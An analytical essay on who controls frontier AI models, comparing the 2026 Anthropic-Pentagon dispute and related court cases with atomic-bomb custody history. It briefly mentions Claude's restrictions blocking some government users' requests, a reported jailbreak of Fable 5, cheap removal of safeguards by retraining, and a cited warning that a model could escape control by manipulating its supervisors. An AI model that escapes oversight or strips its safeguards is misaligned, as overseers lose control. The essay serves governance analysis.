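The formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Amodei. Michael warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and wrote that the company wanted "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that, at a meeting in December, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the two limits.

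Anthropic had offered the exceptions to make its limits more flexible, but to a commander the offer meant that he might have to call the company in the middle of an operation and be refused. Even so, the two sides kept negotiating, and on 4 March, a day after the designation, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close" to a deal.

OpenAI, a rival company, announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The following week, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might approve of one military strike and not another, but "You don't get to weigh in on that," according to Beadon, Moody and colleagues, who write for the website Techdirt.

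### Two courts and two answers

Anthropic brought two cases because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation while it considered the first case. According to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed the financial harm to one company against the danger of courts managing how the military obtained AI during an armed conflict.

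Lin decided the second case on 27 August, largely in Anthropic's favour. She ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for criticising its views, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in this case defined a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" might sabotage or subvert a national security system, and she found that Anthropic did not fit the definition. She also found that the statute did not let Hegseth forbid contractors from doing unrelated business with the company. She accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

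On 25 September the appeals court reached nearly the opposite result, ruling two to one under a 2018 supply-chain security law. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's decision. The majority held that the department had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term the department thought essential, not because of the company's opinions. It also thought Anthropic had received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest its exclusion. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the President and the Secretary of War had to decide how to balance the risks. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

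Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. The company argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). The petition was still pending in late November.

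### The developer's continuing influence

The Pentagon argued that a developer keeps some influence over its model after the military has it, and that this influence is a security risk. The two courts disagreed partly because "influence" can mean several things.

Michael's memorandum emphasised direct interference, such as switching the model off, but the evidence before Lin did not support this fear. Anthropic could not alter or shut down the models on the Pentagon's systems, or see what users asked them. To change a model's behaviour, it had to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud suppliers would test before using. The company also had no technical means of enforcing its two limits, which existed only in the contract. By August the government had largely dropped the claim that Anthropic had secret access.

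Influence through training is harder to dismiss. A developer shapes what a model will and won't do before delivering it, and nobody can fully predict the result. The appeals court noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. Lin had examined one such incident, in 2025, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

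Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas suggested at the May hearing that the judges could set aside the "kill switch" idea because the model would still be unpredictable. But every developer's models are unpredictable, and the government conceded to Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than others. Its case against Anthropic in particular therefore depended on trust. Its lawyer, Sharon Swingle, told the appeals judges that Anthropic might well add new limits later. Anthropic's lawyer, Kelly Dunbar, replied that a department that did not trust a supplier could simply stop buying from it.

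Swingle's concern is a good reason for the military not to depend on a supplier whose conditions might change, but it does not by itself settle whether the Pentagon could also exclude Claude from its contractors' work. The best argument for that wider ban is that a department that stopped buying Claude directly might still receive it inside another company's product. *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, argues that the ruling leaves contractors uncertain about what else might count as a risk.

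The Pentagon's complaint resembles the one General Nichols made in 1948 about divided command over the bomb. But the Atomic Energy Commission had to deliver weapons when the President ordered it to, while Anthropic could lawfully decline to sell. After delivery, it had less control than the Commission's custodians, who could lock up a capsule at a bomber base.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

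While the Pentagon was removing Claude, other parts of the government wanted Anthropic's newest model, Mythos. The model was unusually good at finding software flaws, and on 7 April the company announced that it would give it only to selected organisations for defensive work. Amodei discussed it with White House officials ten days later. Lin cites news reports from about that time that NASA and the National Security Agency, the Defense Department agency that spies on foreign communications, had begun using it.

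In early June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class with extra safeguards, to the public. According to Masnick, also of Techdirt, the company shut off access to both Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5 on 12 June, after the administration imposed export controls on them. *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the order as a directive to halt foreign use.

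The government believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also runs AI models for customers in its data centres, had reportedly alerted officials. Anthropic said the problem was limited and did not justify such broad restrictions. The Cairo Review notes that the government made no evidence public, and concludes that officials and companies improvised the decision because nobody had settled who could restrict a model's release.

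The restriction was temporary, but it showed how much control the government could exercise without custody. Officials left the weights with Anthropic and used export law to limit which customers outside the government could use the models. In the earlier Pentagon dispute, by contrast, the company had tried to limit the government's own use of a model.

### The White House accord and the task force

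On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement on AI safety with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the message to the companies as "police yourselves". The White House was considering whether to give the commitments legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

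Five days later Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). Its head is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a civilian outside the Pentagon, but several of the intelligence agencies he coordinates are part of it. The task force therefore does not separate civilian from military control as Congress tried to in 1946.

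On 3 December the White House said that the six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Reuters, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), adds that minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. These commitments concern how the companies check their own work, but they leave the model weights with the companies and do not settle who may refuse a military use.

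### A commission or a national project

Some writers want the government to go further and take the Atomic Energy Commission as a model. OODA Loop, a website on technology and security, summarises a proposal for the federal government to own AI infrastructure while private companies operate it, just as contractors ran the Commission's plants. If "infrastructure" included the models, the government would own the weights, although contractors might still store them on their computers.

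Such a commission might not be able to refuse a military request. If Congress copied the delivery clause of the 1946 Act, the President could order the commission to give the Pentagon a model for any purpose the law allowed. Companies would lose the power to decline a contract, and the commission would gain a similar power only if Congress wrote one into the law.

Other proposals are modelled on the wartime bomb project. In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could match people at most kinds of mental work. If it followed the original closely, the government would control the model's weights in secret and the military might run the work.

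In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) argue instead for a public programme under civilian leadership, modelled on the Apollo moon landings. Martell had been the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer. They think secret, centralised development would concentrate power in a few hands, make the public distrust AI and encourage a military race with China. They also argue that AI has many uses, whereas the Manhattan Project had to produce one weapon.

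Chessen and Martell's plan would spread federal money across research, education, energy and safety, but it does not specify who would hold the model weights. Civilian leadership would not guarantee the openness they want either, since the Atomic Energy Commission was civilian and highly secretive. They expect the programme to help defence as well as civilian life, so someone would still have to decide which models the military received and on what conditions.

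### Inspection, regulation or the market

Vermeer (2024) compares AI with nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND. He thinks nuclear governance could be a suitable model for AI that poses serious risks of broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire, and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. He warns that non-physical assets are far harder to control.

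He draws mainly on international nuclear history, including the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert civilian material to weapons. He also recalls that Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace initiative sought an international body that could itself possess nuclear material. An AI agency that could possess model weights would put some of them outside any one president's control, while one that only inspected would leave each country to divide control between its civilians and its military.

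Emily de La Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic prefer the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which opened nuclear power to private companies. In *AI Regulatory Lessons from the Atomic Age* (The National Interest, 2025), they argue that the United States needs clear federal rules that encourage commercial development, and they praise the 1954 law for putting private industry under a single federal regulator. Under a similar law for AI, companies would keep the model weights and the regulator would set conditions for using them.

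The 1954 Act offers less guidance on military use, because it kept nuclear weapons under government control, so no company could refuse to let the military use one. The single regulator had mixed success because it had to promote the industry it regulated.

The opinion article that OODA Loop summarises treats the Commission as a warning against state ownership. It argues that the government put weapons ahead of electricity and stifled innovation, and it recommends market-driven experimentation with light regulation. The Commission did give priority to weapons in its early years. The article is less convincing when it suggests that a different policy could have made electricity almost free, because nuclear power stations are expensive to build. It also underplays how soon Congress ended the state's monopoly on nuclear power.

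Under the critics' approach, companies would keep the weights and could refuse to sell to the military, as Anthropic did. Supporters must therefore accept either that companies will sometimes limit military use or that the government may punish them for trying.

The table compares these arrangements. Where a proposal leaves a point open, the entry is an inference from its atomic model.

| Arrangement | Who would hold the weights | Who could order military use | Who could refuse |
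|---|---|---|---|
| December 2026 | Companies, with some models also on government systems | The President and the Secretary of War, once the military has access | Companies, at the risk of exclusion from defence work |
| Federal ownership with private operators | The government or its contractors | The President | The agency, only if Congress gave it that right |
| Manhattan-style project | The government | The President | Nobody outside the government |
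| Apollo-style programme | Left open | The President, for models the government controlled | Companies, for models they kept |
| International inspection | Companies or governments | Each national government | Left to each country; inspectors could report breaches |
| Regulation on the 1954 model | Companies | The President, for models the military had obtained | Companies, unless the law compelled them to supply |
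| Market with light regulation | Companies | The President, for models the military had bought | Companies |

The Cairo Review predicts "soft nationalization", in which the companies stay in private hands but lose some of their freedom to refuse the government. It expects the government to demand assured access, and the right to override a company's limits, if the armed forces come to depend on frontier AI. The history of the bomb partly supports this prediction, since civilian custody weakened as the military needed weapons ready at short notice. In February 2026, however, Hegseth said he had many other suppliers, and he chose to exclude Anthropic instead of compelling it to supply Claude.

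## Why custody of a bomb and custody of an AI model differ

Proposals to put frontier AI under a commission or a national project mostly assume that a government could hold a model much as the Atomic Energy Commission held a bomb. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that look to nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz argues that the differences between nuclear weapons and AI are also useful because they help identify nuclear policies that would fail for AI. The works fall into four subjects, none of which is how a single government divides control between civilians and the military. Comparisons below without a named author are inferences from the history of atomic custody.

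### What the giver keeps

Only one party could have custody of a bomb at a time. When the Commission delivered nine bombs to the Air Force in 1951, it had nine fewer, and anyone with access to the stores could count the bombs. A developer that supplies an AI model sends a copy of the weights and keeps the original, so both sides have the whole model, and neither can tell whether the other has made more copies.

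Copying is also quick. Suppose a model's weights are a trillion numbers, each stored in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A link that sustains 10 billion bits per second would move it in 800 seconds, a little over 13 minutes.

Real models are this large. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, lists Qwen3-Max, released by the Chinese company Alibaba in September 2025, at a trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, at 2.8 trillion. At one byte per parameter, sending Kimi K3 over the same link would take about 37 minutes.

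The first of a custodian's duties in the 1948 list was to account for every weapon. A custodian of model weights can count the copies they know about but cannot prove that there are no others. Taking a model back doesn't solve this, because a military user could return it and keep a copy. If the armed forces had returned bombs after an emergency, the Commission would have known if any were missing.

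Copying would have made the old dispute easier to settle in one respect. Bradbury wanted the bombs to stay with civilians partly so that his scientists could keep studying them. A civilian agency could give the military an AI model and keep studying its own copy.

### Access is already use

Bombs served their purpose by being ready for use, so an officer could have custody of one for years without anyone having to decide whether to use it.

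An AI model is useful only when it runs, and a busy organisation may run it all day. Once the military has access to a model for sorting intelligence or looking for flaws in software, it is already using the model, so whoever grants access also grants most of the authority to use it.

A president can reserve the rare decision to use an atomic bomb for himself, but he could not approve every request an analyst types into an AI model. He would have to set general rules for permitted uses and leave others to apply them. That is closer to Eisenhower's advance instructions to his commanders than to NSC-30, which kept the decision to use atomic weapons with the President.

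*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2025), an article for AI Frontiers, points out that a country either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even an old, crude one changes its position in the world, while the value of AI rises gradually with performance. A government could therefore divide custody of AI by ability, much as Truman divided custody of the bomb by component and Eisenhower by explosive yield. For instance, it could give the armed forces last year's model freely and the newest one only for stated purposes.

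### Civilian and military work

An atomic bomb has almost no civilian use, and its materials are fairly easy to tell apart from ordinary reactor fuel. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, note that a power station can run without enriching uranium to bomb grade or extracting plutonium from spent fuel, the two processes that produce material for bombs. They find no similar separation between civilian and weapons uses of AI. A system that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

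Exclusive public ownership would be much more disruptive for AI models than it was for fissile material. In 1946 Congress could make the Commission the owner of all fissile material because hardly anyone outside the government had any or needed it. If Congress did the same with frontier models, it would take away tools that companies and their customers use every day. Vermeer thinks an attempt at sole ownership of frontier AI might prove as unrealistic as the American hope of keeping an atomic monopoly.

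In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why the mixture of uses also makes inspection hard. Inspectors can visit a nuclear power station without learning much about the country's armed forces. To check what an AI model is for, they might have to see its algorithms, its training data and how people use it, which could expose both military and commercial secrets.

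Vaynman and Volpe think governments could create the missing distinction between military and civilian AI themselves. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. Later they put the missiles in hardened silos and kept the space rockets above ground, so observers could tell which was which. Governments and companies might agree to run military AI on separate networks and special hardware, with a digital mark that inspectors could verify.

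Marking would help a civilian agency track the AI systems that the military declared. It would help less with ordinary commercial models, which an officer could use for military work without marking anything.

### How long a lead lasts

In 1947 the armed forces could get an atomic bomb only from the Atomic Energy Commission. The Pentagon can now buy AI from several companies, as Hegseth reminded Anthropic, and anyone can download a model whose developer has published the weights. The custodian of the best restricted model can therefore withhold only its advantage over the best model available elsewhere.

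Open-weight models now trail proprietary models by months. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days that open-weight models took to reach scores proprietary models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177 days behind.

Most other estimates are longer. In May, Epoch AI put the average gap since January at four months. In April, the US government's testing centre, CAISI, found that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The gap also depends heavily on the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison, found that open models were four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions but eight to ten months behind on private ones.

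The ability to find and exploit software flaws matters most to the military, and the lead over open-weight models is somewhat longer there. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute measured a lead of four to seven months for models released in 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October) gives a lag of six to seven months for the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3.

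A single AI model can perform unevenly across tasks, as Kimi K3 does. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported in July that Kimi K3 had beaten the leading American models at one kind of programming. A joint evaluation by the British and American government testers, UK AISI / CAISI (2026), then found it significantly weaker than the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Decoder suggests that distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs, may explain the difference.

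The Soviet Union learned nothing from a bomb in a locked store, but a rival can learn from a model without having its weights, because every answer the model gives a customer could become training material. A custodian could therefore guard the weights perfectly and still lose part of their value through ordinary use.

The gap could grow again. *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that chip export controls and a crackdown on distillation might leave Chinese models up to nine months behind. Even that would be much shorter than the gap between the first American and Soviet atomic tests, which was just over four years.

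A lead this short leaves a civilian custodian in a weak bargaining position. If the custodian refused to supply its newest model, the military could run an open-weight model on its own computers and be some months behind. The refusal would matter most where the newest model could do something no other model could.

### Replacement and unintended actions

Custody agreements also take time to negotiate, and AI models are soon replaced. According to Epoch AI's records, OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and five numbered successors by 23 April 2026, or about one every seven weeks. The Commission and the Defense Department needed ten months just to put their 1951 agreement on stockpile operations into effect. An agreement about one named AI model could be obsolete before it took effect, so a useful agreement would have to cover models not yet built or tested.

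A model may also do things that nobody intended. A bomb could explode by accident, but it could not take a series of steps towards a result. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) warns in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* that a sufficiently powerful model could escape human control before its training was complete, for instance by manipulating the people supervising it.

An AI model's own behaviour could become dangerous while the model was still with its first custodian. Supporters of civilian custody in the 1940s wanted to prevent other people from misusing bombs, and the Commission could do part of that job with locks and guards. A civilian custodian of AI would also need people who could test the model and recognise when its behaviour had changed.

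### Computing power as the nearer match

Supporters of controlling computing power accept most of these differences and propose that governments keep custody of the machines instead. Developers need large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, and more to run it for many users. Klyman and Piliero consider this the one fortunate similarity with the bomb, because both technologies depend on limited physical inputs. They estimated in 2024 that the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's supply of computing power for AI.

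Few companies can make the chips. Horowitz and Kahn write that Nvidia dominates design and the Taiwanese company TSMC dominates production of the most advanced chips, using machines from a single supplier, ASML. Data centres also need a great deal of electricity. Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa*, calls power generation perhaps the most critical bottleneck, and cites projections that data centres' share of American electricity will rise from 4 to 9 per cent by 2030.

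Chips are also like plutonium in that giving more to one user leaves less for others. While a data centre runs a model for the Air Force, it cannot use the same chips for a bank, so a custodian would again have something to withhold. A civilian agency that owned data centres could allot computing time to the military, and Congress could let the President direct it to allot more, as the Act of 1946 did with bombs.

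Private cloud companies currently have much of this power. The Cairo Review expects them to act almost as regulators, sharing control over the release of new models with developers and governments.

Supporters of the analogy point out some of its weaknesses. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who favour controls on computing power, concede that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive. They also see no nuclear parallel to the release of trained weights. Baker, another researcher in the review, is more hopeful and thinks countries could verify an AI treaty about as well as they have verified nuclear ones if they focused on chips and developed the methods early.

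Horowitz and Kahn are doubtful. They cite reports that smugglers have taken large numbers of Nvidia's advanced chips to China, and they expect Chinese companies to make their own eventually. They also point out that better methods can reduce the computing power a developer needs.

Epoch AI's estimates support that last point. Epoch estimates that training GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, though it calls this figure speculative. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model released less than six months later, took about 5.8 × 10²⁴, roughly an eleventh as many. It scored 148 on Epoch's index of ability, against 150 for GPT-5. Bomb designers also learned to use less plutonium, but physics set a minimum, and nobody knows of a similar minimum for AI.

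Older abilities are even harder to control. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. Controlling computing power could slow the largest training runs and limit how many copies of a model someone can run at once, but it could not keep last year's abilities from a determined user with a good desktop computer.

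The table sets out how far computing power fits where model weights do not.

| Property | Atomic bomb | Model weights | Computing power | Who draws the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After a handover | The giver has one fewer | The giver still has the model | The giver has less to use | Inference from the custody history |
| Counting | Every weapon | Known copies only | Chips, except smuggled ones | Inference; Horowitz and Kahn on smuggling |
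| Civilian uses | Almost none | Many | Many | Klyman and Piliero; Horowitz and Kahn for models; inference for chips |
| Amount needed | Physics sets a minimum | One copy | Falls as methods improve | Horowitz and Kahn on methods; the rest is inference |
| New versions | Every few years | Every few months | About once a year | Inference, using Epoch AI for models and Poneman for chips |

### Protecting the weights

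A custodian could also try to keep the only copies of the weights on a few well-protected machines, so that easy copying would matter less. Even a simple limit on outgoing traffic would help. At 10 megabits per second, the one-terabyte file in the earlier example would take just over nine days to leave the building, which would give the guards time to notice.

Hastings-Woodhouse cites a RAND study which found that companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights without help from the government. If that is right, better security would involve the government in custody of the weights. The Commission was in much the same position when it relied on soldiers to guard its bombs.

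The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work Hatz describes, points out that Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its precautions. He expects that the main ideas behind powerful AI would leak even from a project as secretive as Los Alamos.

Stolen weights would also be more useful to a thief than stolen bomb designs were. Soviet scientists saved time by using the stolen designs, but they still had to build reactors and produce plutonium. Someone who stole a model's weights would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it.

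Vermeer advises governments to be wary of any policy that depends heavily on controlling software or weights. He cites the American government's attempt to restrict the spread of free encryption software. The attempt failed, partly because constitutional protection for free speech made its legal basis doubtful. The comparison works better for models that developers publish than for those they keep private, because companies have good commercial reasons to protect a product that was expensive to develop.

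Protecting a model for a limited time can be worthwhile. If rivals will match it within three to ten months, a custodian who protects it for a year preserves most of its competitive value. Temporary protection is less reassuring when the model has a dangerous ability, because a stolen copy would keep that ability after newer models had overtaken it.

### Powers that do not depend on possession

The parts of the atomic arrangement that worked without civilian custody are easier to apply to AI. Presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons even after the armed forces took custody of all of them. For AI, a president or Congress would first have to specify which uses needed separate approval. These might include letting a model choose human targets or break into another country's networks. Everyday work could continue under general rules.

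The approval would need some means of enforcement. Klyman and Piliero quote Jason Matheny, a former White House national security official, who said the United States needed to find "the permissive action link for AI". Their article shows that this is difficult, because anyone who has the weights can cheaply remove a model's safeguards by training it a little further. A bomb crew could not easily rebuild a warhead without its lock.

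A lock on an AI model would be more secure if the model ran on computers that someone else controlled and the military sent its requests there. Commanders would object that they might lose the connection in a war. Wiesner answered the same worry about nuclear codes by saying that a headquarters able to send an order could also send a code. That answer is weaker for an AI model, because a unit needs a code only once but needs the model all day.

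A liaison body with a right of appeal, like the Military Liaison Committee, could also work without exclusive possession. According to The Cairo Review, nobody has settled how to resolve disputes among AI developers, cloud companies, intelligence agencies and policymakers. A standing committee could at least have made Anthropic and the Pentagon state their reasons in writing before Hegseth's deadline.

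The hard part would be deciding who has the final say in disputes between an AI company and the military. The Commission and the armed forces both belonged to the executive branch, so the President could settle their disputes. A private company is outside the executive branch and would have little faith in an appeal to a president who had already sided with the Pentagon.

For a project under government control, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board of technical experts with legal authority from Congress to approve or reject the training of new models and any wider permissions for them. This would be a stronger check than the Commission, which could not refuse the President. Staff could also raise safety objections through a protected channel, where someone else would present their case to keep them anonymous.

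The duty to inform Congress would be the easiest part to copy, because Congress can demand reports about things the government does not own. But the wording would matter, because the general duty in the 1954 Act let the Defense Department decide what to report and when.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests more definite triggers for reporting. The technical staff of a government project would report at regular intervals, whenever they increased the computing power behind a model by a set amount, and whenever a model showed an ability on a fixed list. The reports would go to the project's leaders and auditors, but Congress could require copies. Officials would then have less room to decide what to report.

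### Soldiers at Site Baker and engineers at AI companies

A government that took custody of a frontier model would depend on the company's engineers, much as the Commission's few civilians at Site Baker depended on soldiers.

The government has relied on contractors for atomic work from the beginning. According to Poneman, a former deputy secretary of energy, it brought in DuPont and Union Carbide during the war because it lacked the technical and managerial ability to do the job itself. The Energy Department's laboratories now have more than 95,000 contractors, and about 14,000 federal officials supervise them, "at least theoretically", Poneman writes.

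The soldiers at Site Baker answered to the same President as the Commission, and he could order them to stay at their posts. Engineers at an AI company can resign, and their employer can turn down the next contract. The Cairo Review similarly argues that a nationalised laboratory in China could fall behind if it lost its best researchers, even with privileged access to the state's computers.

The Commission was short of staff to look after the bombs, but the scientists in its laboratories designed them and knew how they worked. A government that took over a company's weights would have the model but might not know how to make a better one. Unless it had engineers who could train a replacement, as Anthropic had to do to change Claude's behaviour, its model would soon be outdated.

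Officials would also depend on the company to tell them what the model could do, much as the Commission in 1949 depended on the Pentagon to explain how many bombs the military needed. The government has some expertise of its own, since CAISI tests models such as DeepSeek V4 Pro. But testing a finished model takes far fewer people than building the next one.
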